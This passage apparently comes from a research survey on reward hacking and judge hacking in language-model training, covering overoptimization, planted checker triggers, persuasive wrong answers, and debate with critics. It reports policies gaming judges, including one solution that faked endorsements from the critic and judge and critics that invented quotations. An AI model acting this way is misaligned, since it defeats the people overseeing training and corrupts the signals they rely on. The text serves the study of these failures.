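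With larger reward models, the policy's true reward peaked higher and then declined more slowly. More labels helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but repeating the same 2,000 four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

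They also worked out what purely random error in the reward model would do. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. If V is the variance of the true reward and N is the variance of the noise, then

expected gain in true reward = gain in proxy reward × V / (V + N)

When the true reward and the noise have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. True reward still rises whenever proxy reward does, so this kind of noise cannot explain curves that turn downwards. The researchers attributed the downturn mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as much longer ones.

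All the labels in this experiment were right by definition. The decline therefore came entirely from the reward model's failure to reproduce the trusted scorer's preferences, and the researchers stated that their setup left out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. A reward model trained on debate verdicts has both problems:

proxy reward − true reward = (proxy reward − judge's approval rate) + (judge's approval rate − true reward)

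More labels and a larger model can reduce the fitting error in the first bracket, but they don't reduce the judge's own error in the second. In the three-answer example, the fitting error is zero, and the judge's bias alone causes the collapse.

The two errors can reinforce each other. At b = 0.02, if the reward model scores persuasive answers at 1.00 instead of 0.98, accuracy falls from 31% to 14%. If it scores them at 0.96, accuracy rises to 55%. An error of 0.02 would be hard to notice in a test of the reward model, but strong optimization turns it into a large change in accuracy.

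*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge with a fixed bias shifts the reward curve by a constant, so the bias cannot make the proxy score rise while the true score falls. A steady gap between the two scores can therefore come from a judge that overrates every answer equally, but if the scores move in opposite directions, the policy has found answers that the judge overrates more than others.

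### What more labels can buy

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues propose one. If a reward model learns from M comparisons and training may move the policy by at most K nats, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

The argument treats training as a choice among many possible answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of N draws beats the average by about √(2 ln N) standard deviations. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, so they can support a gain of only about √(2 ln M) standard deviations, however far the policy moves. Moving it further increases KL divergence without any information about which answers are better to guide it.

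To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the trusted scorer and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the largest gain from best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so this test barely distinguishes the two logarithmic forms. The difference was clearer for the 4-billion-parameter model, where √ln M fit better than ln M.

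Under either form, extra labels bring sharply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, going from 600 labels to 300,000 would increase the gain by only 40%.

The researchers then made the labels noisy by having the trusted scorer choose between answers at random, with a higher chance of picking the better one when the difference in reward was larger. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The same formula still explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation. Their theory predicts the same growth with noisy labels, but with a smaller guaranteed gain. They suggest the noise takes more comparisons to average out.

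These flips were more common for close pairs, so they were not strictly random. But a worse answer never won more often than a better one, so the right order could still be recovered from enough labels. Neither the theory nor the experiment covers a debate judge who prefers persuasive wrong answers and so reverses the order for some pairs.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues show that the results of training can vary widely when the checker's errors have a pattern. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic problems with several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each of the 500 training steps used four answers to each of 64 new problems. The checker made only one type of error, which the researchers had added. They then tested the models on 500 more problems.

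| Error added to the checker | Qwen: problems solved | OLMo: problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
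| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers sort the outcomes into three groups. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. Accepting near misses or the word "Certainly" led the policy to improve and then plateau well short of what it could have learned. Accepting "python" led to collapse. These patterns held across three repetitions and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

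One of the random errors may have done more than delay learning. When the checker rejected half of the correct answers, OLMo finished 13.5 points below its error-free result. Longer training might have closed that gap, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

Training plateaus because the policy runs out of answers with different rewards to compare. When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all the answers to each problem then earned the same reward, so their advantages were zero. The policy had learned to get close to the right number, and getting closer earned no more reward. Qwen lost little ability under the "Certainly" trigger. It still solved 90.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after error-free training.

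The two trigger words led to different outcomes because each came with a different way of answering. The policy that learned to say "Certainly" put the word at the start of its answer and then mostly did the sum properly, while the policy that learned to say "python" wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the program's output.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues computed a trigger's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have if a perfect checker set the rewards. It is positive when those answers are better than the others and negative when they are worse. The researchers then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of those runs show the pattern:

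| Trigger | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that accompanied good answers spread even when they were fairly rare, and led to plateaus. Phrases that accompanied bad answers led to collapse if they were common, as when the policy learned to repeat the prompt, which contains the phrase "reason step by". Rare ones tended to disappear as the policy learned to answer correctly. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of answers at the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about much rarer triggers.

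A rare trigger could disappear partly because this checker accepted every correct answer. A wrong answer with the trigger earned no more than a correct one, so the outcome depended on which the policy learned first. In the three-answer example, the judge rejects a tenth of the correct answers, which gives persuasive answers a permanent advantage. Debate judges also reject some correct answers, so a trick that always works on them could be more dangerous than these experiments suggest.

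The checker's starting error rate did not predict how well the trained policies performed. When the researchers narrowed the range of near misses to numbers on one side of the right answer, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the trained policies were worse, especially OLMo. The policies learned to overestimate or underestimate, depending on which side was accepted. By contrast, a checker that rejected every correct answer in English began with a false-negative rate close to 100% but only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by adding repetitive English words.

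Policies did not learn to exploit every trigger. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did it no harm. Policies also struggled to exploit a checker that accepted wrong answers within a certain length range, unless the range was wide or close to their usual length.

Finally, the researchers replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on some of the training steps. When they used the perfect checker on one step in ten, most of the runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. With the "python" trigger, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the policies kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything and so provided no learning signal, which meant that all the useful learning came from the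 perfect checker. These policies could presumably start exploiting the trigger again if the perfect checker were removed.

### Which weaknesses a policy finds

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a policy won't necessarily exploit the worst one first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted the order from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × how often the policy uses the trick × how often the judge accepts it

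Exposure is the number of times per step that the trick earns a reward at the start of training. With 256 answers per step, as in their experiments, the persuasive answers in the three-answer example would have an exposure of about 5.

The researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with rewards from seven language model judges that could see the correct answer. They looked for 14 tricks, such as replying with a single brace or only the words "Thought process:". The untrained policy used these tricks only 19 times in 174,760 answers, and without help it exploited none within 300 training steps, so the researchers first taught it to use each one at a low rate.

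The policy learned to exploit at least one trick in 12 of the main runs, and the first it learned was always the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of the 12. The policy never learned to exploit a trick with an exposure below 1.92. The tricks it did learn had earned 234 to 804 rewards beforehand, and doubling a trick's exposure roughly halved the time the policy took to learn it. The researchers recorded their predictions before training six further runs with only two tricks each, and the results confirmed the pattern.

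Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy solved about 17% of the time. The policy never adopted the tricks on easy problems, which it originally solved about 76% of the time, even with exposures of up to 9.4. When most answers in a group fail, an accepted trick stands out and gets about 2.6 times as large an advantage as it does on easy problems. This is a problem for debate, which is meant for hard questions.

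In several runs, a second trick later replaced the first. Exposure did not predict these replacements, but the judge always accepted the new trick more often than the old one. This matches the late stage of the three-answer example, where only answers with an above-average approval rate can keep becoming more common.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how long a policy takes to find a planted bias. They trained Qwen3-4B either to follow detailed instructions or to answer health questions. A language model judge scored each answer, and the researchers added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature. The features were particular words, a rigid format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself.

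They dated each discovery to the step when the bonus had clearly pulled the proxy reward away from the judge's original score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. They also computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if successful answers were more likely than others to have the feature. The last column compares the trained policy with one trained without the bonus, on a benchmark for the same type of task.

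| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Step of discovery | Odds ratio | Change in benchmark score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | −4.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | −3.0 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | −6.0 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 301 | 0.86 | −6.0 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | −11.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | −9.6 |

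The policy never found the bonus for blessings when following instructions or for the rigid format when answering health questions, probably because it hardly ever produced those features. On each task, it took longer to find the bonus for features that successful answers tended to lack. The order was the same for bonuses from 0.3 to 1.0.

The biases that policies took longest to exploit also did the most damage. This fits what Egashira and colleagues found about conditional advantage. A feature that often accompanies good answers spreads early, along with real skill, and does less harm. A feature that accompanies bad answers spreads later, because its reward must first outweigh the rest of the reward, but it then displaces good answers. With six successful runs, the evidence for this pattern is only suggestive. A developer who tested a judge for 200 training steps would have missed both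 of the most harmful biases.

Once the policy found a feature, it usually exploited it quickly. For every feature except the rigid format, the share of high-scoring answers with the feature grew by at least 40 percentage points over the next 100 steps. When the researchers directly asked the model to use the rigid format, it did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

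### Judges with their own weaknesses

In the experiments above, researchers planted either the judge's error or the policy's tendency to trigger it, but the same outcome can occur when neither is planted. *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge that gave undue credit to phrases that introduce reasoning. After training with this judge, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers.

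A policy can learn to make ordinary mistakes look right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports an experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, in which the judge could not see the correct answers. Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. After one round of training, the share of wrong answers that the original judge accepted rose from 65% to 89% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 44% to 93% for one with 8 billion. The policies made about as many mistakes as before, but their wrong answers had become more persuasive. When the reward came from an answer key instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's errors did not increase.

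In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) repeated this kind of test with separate judges that stayed fixed during training. The experiment covered 12 pairings of a policy with a judge, again on GSM8K and without an answer key or a KL penalty. The table shows results for six of the pairings and for policies trained on the true reward. Accuracy and acceptance are for 200 problems the policy did not train on, while the last column covers answers given during training.

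| Judge | Policy size | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
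| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |
| True reward | 0.5B | 33% → 32% | – | – |
| True reward | 1.5B | 61% → 65% | – | – |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points during training. Four points is about the margin of error for 200 problems, so small gains remain possible. Every judge started with a positive J, between about 0.25 and 0.64 at the threshold used to count acceptances. If the judges' errors had been random, each judge should have improved its policy, at least slowly, but the policies learned to make those errors more common.

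In a larger test on 500 problems, the 1.5B policy trained with the true reward gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The training recipe could therefore improve this policy, and the judges' rewards prevented it. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points with the true reward (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so it might not have improved under any judge. The weaker judges still harmed it, reducing its accuracy to 2% in the worst case.

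Most of the answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with a single flaw. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest Qwen judge accepted it. A critic would have needed to check only one sum, which is a reason to hope that debate can slow judge hacking, as Kenton and colleagues report.

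The policies' accuracy on their own training problems could also have misled a developer. It rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from 23% to 47%. Wang examined four of these and found that the policy had mostly become more consistent. Its random samples resembled the answers to which it already assigned the highest probability, and those answers had not become measurably more accurate.

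Better judges reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Wang measured each judge's quality before training by how often it scored a correct answer above a wrong one. Judges that did better on this test tended to be fooled less by the end of training, and within each model family the larger judge was fooled less than the smaller one. Across families, size was a poor guide. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training the 0.5B policy moved Qwen 37% of the way from its starting point to accepting every wrong answer, Llama 67% and OLMo 85%. There were too few pairings of judge and policy to tell whether the speed at which hacking begins depends on the judge's own quality or on how much better it is than the policy.

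## Experiments that train on debate verdicts

A judge that accepts a fluent solution with one arithmetic error might reject it if a critic pointed out the error. Several teams have trained models on verdicts from debates of this kind, and in nearly all cases the trained models were the debaters. These experiments use the verdicts to update the models directly, without a reward model, so they show how training exploits a judge's errors but not what further errors a reward model would add.

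### Debaters with assigned answers

The earliest experiments could not show whether debate training improves a model's answers, because the researchers told each debater which answer to defend. In 2023, Anthropic reported an experiment in which two debaters trained from Claude 2 argued for opposing answers to questions about a passage that the judge could not read. Neither debater saw the other's argument. The researchers trained the judge on the correct answers while training the debaters, and its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so most of the gain probably came from training the judge.

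*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used the same kind of question but kept the judge fixed while the debaters trained. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on people's verdicts in earlier debates, so it was a kind of reward model that reads the whole debate. Each debater, based on Llama 3 8B, received the judge's confidence in its side as its reward. Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not clearly change its accuracy.

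After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while consultants mostly repeated themselves. Debaters who did well with the training judge also did well with GPT-4o, which had played no part in training (the correlation was 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

Refutation seems to have contributed little to these results. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate, and 75% of the time when it read side-by-side speeches by two consultants who had not seen each other's. Most of the benefit came from seeing the evidence for both answers. A judge that reads one solution and one critique can't compare the evidence for two answers, and depends more on the critic's ability to find a flaw.

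### A critic for a mathematics policy

Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer, so training could improve the answers as well as the arguments. Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and their frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and the researchers held out half for testing. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

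The researchers compared three sources of reward:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Lower end of 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The intervals understate the uncertainty in that figure, because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent and because only one run used the answer key. Even so, both policies trained by the judge came to solve more problems than the judge could, so a policy can learn from a judge that is less capable than it is.

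Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer who uses debate for lack of an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after the peak while reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak.

To follow the judge's quality during training, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. If p is the share of answers that are correct and q the share that the judge accepts, then

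MCC = J × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)))

so MCC always has the same sign as J. It is 0.71 for the judge in the earlier table of 100 answers. With the judge alone, MCC declined steadily as training went on. With a critic it held steady for much longer.

Part of this stability may come from slower training. For the debate runs, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions, so after the same number of steps the debate policy had been optimized less than the policy it was compared with. Slower training alone would delay the peak but would not normally raise it, so the higher peak is better evidence than the stability that the critic helped. A run with the judge alone at the lower learning rate would show how much of the later stability is due to the critic.

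### What the critic caught

One of the published transcripts shows what the policy learned without a critic. In the problem, nine letters arrive in order during the day, each placed on top of a pile, and a secretary types from the top. By lunch, letter 8 has already been typed, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The policy assumed that letter 9 was always typed next and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The policy's solution also included made-up endorsements from the critic and the judge, and ended with remarks about being rewarded. The judge paraphrased the argument and accepted it.

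A critic could have exposed that assumption in one sentence. In a transcript from the debate runs, the proposer looked for the smallest value of an expression and treated a necessary condition as sufficient. The critic, limited to 100 words, replied that the supposed minimum could not occur, and the judge rejected the answer.

Late in the debate runs, the proposer no longer impersonated the judge, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic mostly either pointed to steps the proposer really had skipped, which often convinced the judge, or complained about the problem's wording, for example that it did not specify real or complex numbers. The complaints about wording won some of the eight votes but rarely a majority.

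Without a critic, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became superficial, even though its weights never changed. The policy had learned to write solutions that drew less scrutiny. With a critic, the judge continued to work through solutions step by step.

Kenton and colleagues also trained on only a fifth of the problems. The judge-only policy earned more reward on its training problems sooner, but it was less accurate on held-out problems. The gap between training reward and held-out reward was larger with the answer key than with the judge. This supports the researchers' suggestion that tricks carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill.

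### The critic's takeover

These results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think this kind of judge hacking happens by default in debate training unless the designer restricts the players.

The critic was told to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and lost reward in proportion to any excess, which restored the balance. Accuracy peaked at a similar level under all three limits. At 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. However, a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

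The usual prompt told the critic to act as an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against every solution. Both critics received more reward when the judge rejected the answer, and this reward came to affect the first critic's behavior more than its prompt did.

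### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

In another set of runs, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and letting the proposer reply to the critique slowed it further. Accuracy was lowest without a critic, higher with one, and highest when the proposer could also reply. With the reply, the policy came close to the accuracy that debate had reached with the normal judge.

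The reply helped even though neither side behaved well. Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and proposers answered with capital letters and accusations. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics once it had both speeches. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a reply did not help, presumably because that judge was already performing well without one.

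In the weakened-judge runs with a reply, MCC started lower than in the normal debate runs but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the level. That fits with random errors, which slow learning without stopping it. A falling MCC is more worrying because it shows that training is changing which mistakes the judge makes.

The researchers also tried prompting the players to mislead. A proposer told to give wrong answers began with very low accuracy, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. During training it stopped following the prompt, and its accuracy recovered to roughly the usual peak. When the weakened judge also faced a critic told to mislead, its verdicts got worse, but the proposer's accuracy still improved about as much. The models could stop following these instructions,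 so the runs don't show what training would do to a model with a settled aim of deceiving the judge.

### Changes that did not help

Two changes to the judge-only setup made the results worse. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, on the theory that a correct solution would make the flaws in a wrong one easier to see. The policy hacked this judge faster, because the judge chose between solutions on grounds other than correctness. In the second, the policy had to write its solution as short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting took up capacity the policy needed for reasoning.

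Allowing the judge to declare a draw did not help either, and nor did the frozen critics mentioned earlier.

To find out what limits the critic, the team froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. The critic learned reasonably well when it was rewarded for labelling solutions as correct or incorrect, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. This suggests that the critic could learn to recognize errors but had trouble using them to change the judge's verdict. The judge's verdicts may be too noisy to give the critic a clear training signal, or the judge may stick too closely to its initial assessment. In the second case, some of the judge's errors will remain even when the critic is well informed and honest.

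### A proposer that improves as its judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which judge hacking worsened during debate training while the proposer's accuracy rose. That experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH, an easier set of competition mathematics problems. The weaker of its two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. In the longest debate format, each side spoke twice and the critic spoke last.

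The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emphatic language. In the longer debates, it learned to say at first that the solution seemed correct, then denounce it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer respond. After about 50 training steps, the weaker judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. The same thing happened more slowly with a stronger judge. Yet the proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the weaker judge, it ended up between the results for the judge alone and those for the answer key. That ordering is tentative because the published curves come from a single random seed.

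The result looks paradoxical only if the judge's accuracy is taken as the measure of what it teaches. What counts is J, and a judge can be wrong most of the time while J stays positive. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The critic then becomes so aggressive that the judge accepts only 15% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. These numbers are invented, but they show the pattern:

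| Judge accepts | Policy's answers that are correct | Verdicts that are right | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of correct, 20% of wrong | 50% | 85% | +0.35 | −0.35 |
| 15% of correct, 5% of wrong | 50% | 55% | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 15% of correct, 5% of wrong | 80% | 31% | +0.02 | −0.08 |

J has fallen from 0.70 to 0.10, so training still pushes the policy towards correct answers, but one seventh as strongly. As the policy improves, the judge's accuracy drops further, from 55% to 31%, only because it has more correct answers to reject. Arcadia Alignment also says that a proposer's accuracy can rise even if the judge's does not, as long as the signal is informative on average.

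Learning from such a judge is slow and wasteful. If it gives a yes-or-no verdict on each of eight answers, half of them typically correct, it will reject all eight about 43% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from those debates. The acceptances are still informative, because three quarters of the answers it accepts are correct, compared with half of all the answers.

### When this protection fails

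The policy stops improving if J falls to zero. This could happen if an attack works equally well on every answer, so that the judge accepts 5% of both correct and wrong answers, or accepts no answers at all.

J can also turn negative. Correct solutions to hard problems may be longer or less familiar than wrong ones, so a critic can raise more objections to them. If the judge accepted 6% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones, training would make the policy worse. Yet the judge's overall accuracy would change little. For a policy that is right half the time, it would be 48.5%, compared with 55% for the harsh judge in the table.

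A positive J doesn't protect against reachable errors either, and a harsh judge can make them easier to exploit. Suppose a tenth of the wrong answers use a trick that works on the judge half the time, even after the critic responds, and the judge rejects all the other wrong answers. The judge then accepts 5% of wrong answers overall, so J is still 0.10. But the trick earns an average reward of 0.50, while a correct answer earns 0.15. With the judge that accepted 90% of correct answers, a correct answer would have earned more than the trick. A critic that defeats most correct answers lowers their average reward, so a trick can work less often and still earn more than they do.

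A KL penalty would make the loss permanent even for a policy with no tricks to learn. With a penalty weight of 0.25, as in the earlier example, a policy that starts with half its answers correct would finish with 94% correct under the original judge but only 60% under the harsh one.

Wells and colleagues' proposer apparently avoided these problems for the length of the runs. This is encouraging for a developer who wants only the proposer's answers and will discard the critic, but less so for one who plans to keep using the debates to check those answers after training, because by then the critic's objections carry little information. When the same weights play both roles, as they did in Kenton and colleagues' runs, habits learned as a critic might also affect the model elsewhere, although neither experiment tested for this.

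### Why one judge held up better

The two experiments had more in common than their headline results suggest:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's incentive | Rejection of the answer | Rejection of the answer |
| Last speaker in the main debate runs | Critic | Critic |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words, with a penalty | 768 tokens, including longer arguments |
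| Judge over training | Stable for a long time | Rejected more correct answers |
| Proposer's accuracy | Rose, then held | Rose |

In both cases the critic gained from false negatives and spoke last, so neither feature alone explains the difference. The word limit is a more likely cause, since Kenton and colleagues' critic also came to dominate when there was no limit. They did not report how the proposer performed in those runs, and it may have kept improving, as it did for Wells and colleagues.

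Judge strength probably also contributed. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic turned to bluffing and the judge was easily swayed, much as Llama was. They also warned their judge, in its instructions, that the critic would look for flaws even in a correct solution.

Kenton and colleagues stress the difficulty of the problems. Qwen could already solve most of the MATH problems before training, and the limit on its reasoning left room for improvement. Difficulty matters because the critic is rewarded for winning debates. If the proposer is right 65% of the time, a critic who raises only genuine objections can win at most 35% of debates unless the judge makes mistakes. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, that figure falls to 10%. As training makes the proposer more accurate, the critic can win fewer debates honestly, so a long enough run on any fixed set of problems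 might produce the same spurious attacks.

### Selecting answers instead of training

Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n experiment offers a way to compare debate formats with fewer resources. Its debaters were mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each answer was correct. For each answer, the researchers averaged the judge's estimates after critiques of a chosen strength. They then favoured the answers with the highest averages and checked how many were correct.

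Without a critic, stronger selection made the chosen programs less accurate on competitive programming problems, although the judge rated them higher. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic countered the judge hacking on the programming problems and on formal proofs. A reply from the proposer improved results further on programs and puzzles but worsened them on proofs. Giving the proposer as much extra thinking as the debate had used did not match debate's gains on programs or puzzles, but it worked better than debate on proofs.

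Choosing the strongest critiques helped on five of ten programming problems, where a better critic could compute an input that made the program fail. On another problem, even the strongest critic could not find such an input, and selecting for stronger critiques made the results worse. Critic training may therefore help only where a decisive objection exists and the critic is just able to find it, which seems to narrow the earlier disagreement about whether the critic must train alongside the proposer.

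In a follow-up posted with Arcadia Alignment's report, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques greatly improved the selection, while choosing the most damaging critique added little except in the programming debates with a reply. This suggests that the number of critiques matters more than their strength, as one would expect if many errors occurred because a critic happened to miss a flaw.

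Best-of-n results can't show how a trained policy would behave. Choosing the best of 20 answers moves the policy by at most about 2 nats, and the selection is made separately for each question, so a trick that works on every question doesn't become more common from one to the next. Reinforcement learning can train the policy to use such a trick on every problem, so a frozen critic that is good enough against Arcadia's selected answers might still fail in training.

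### A debate format that taught almost nothing

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models in a more elaborate format, prover-estimator debate. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks the claim it thinks the estimator is most wrong about, and the process repeats on that claim until it reaches one simple enough to check. The format's designers wanted to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw among claims that are too hard to examine.

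Both players started as Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion parameters, and the questions were about long passages of text. Larger commercial models checked the final claims by majority vote. The estimator trained on these checks every iteration. The prover trained on its rewards every fifth iteration, with a KL penalty, for up to 100 iterations.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence remained almost flat, so its behaviour had hardly changed. Runs using models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator put nearly every probability close to one half.

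Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that scale alone does not explain it. The evidence for this is weak, because the prover had only about 20 rounds of updates and the models struggled to produce coherent claims. In the abstract, they also describe agents converging on strategies that exploit the estimator, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed. The rewards were only weakly related to correctness, so the experiment resembles training with J near zero. It shows that a format with good theoretical properties can still produce verdicts too noisy to learn from, but it does not test whether capable models would exploit that format.

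### Training a separate model on debate labels

No experiment appears to have trained a reward model on debate verdicts and then trained a policy against it. Elasky and colleagues did not train on their labels, and *AgentArk* used no judge. The closest experiments train a separate model to classify answers as correct or incorrect, as a reward model does when it learns from yes-or-no verdicts.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model as the judge. Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model argued for and against each answer to a set of science questions. The judge then labelled the answers, and another 7-billion-parameter model, the student, learned from 5,000 of its labels. Debate improved neither model's accuracy. The judge was right 67.6% of the time without debate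 and 66.7% after three rounds, while the student's accuracy was 82.6% without debate and 82.2% after three rounds.

The judge was probably too weak to follow the arguments. In one example, a question about what organic chemistry studies, it correctly rejected "hydrogen" at first but accepted it after a debater pointed out that hydrogen is abundant in living things. The student was about 15 points more accurate than the labels it was trained on, so it must have failed to reproduce many of the judge's errors. Perhaps the errors followed no pattern that was easy to learn, or the student could already answer the questions correctly. When a stronger model gave the judge background information instead of a debate, label accuracy rose by 7.3 points but student accuracy rose by only 2.2.

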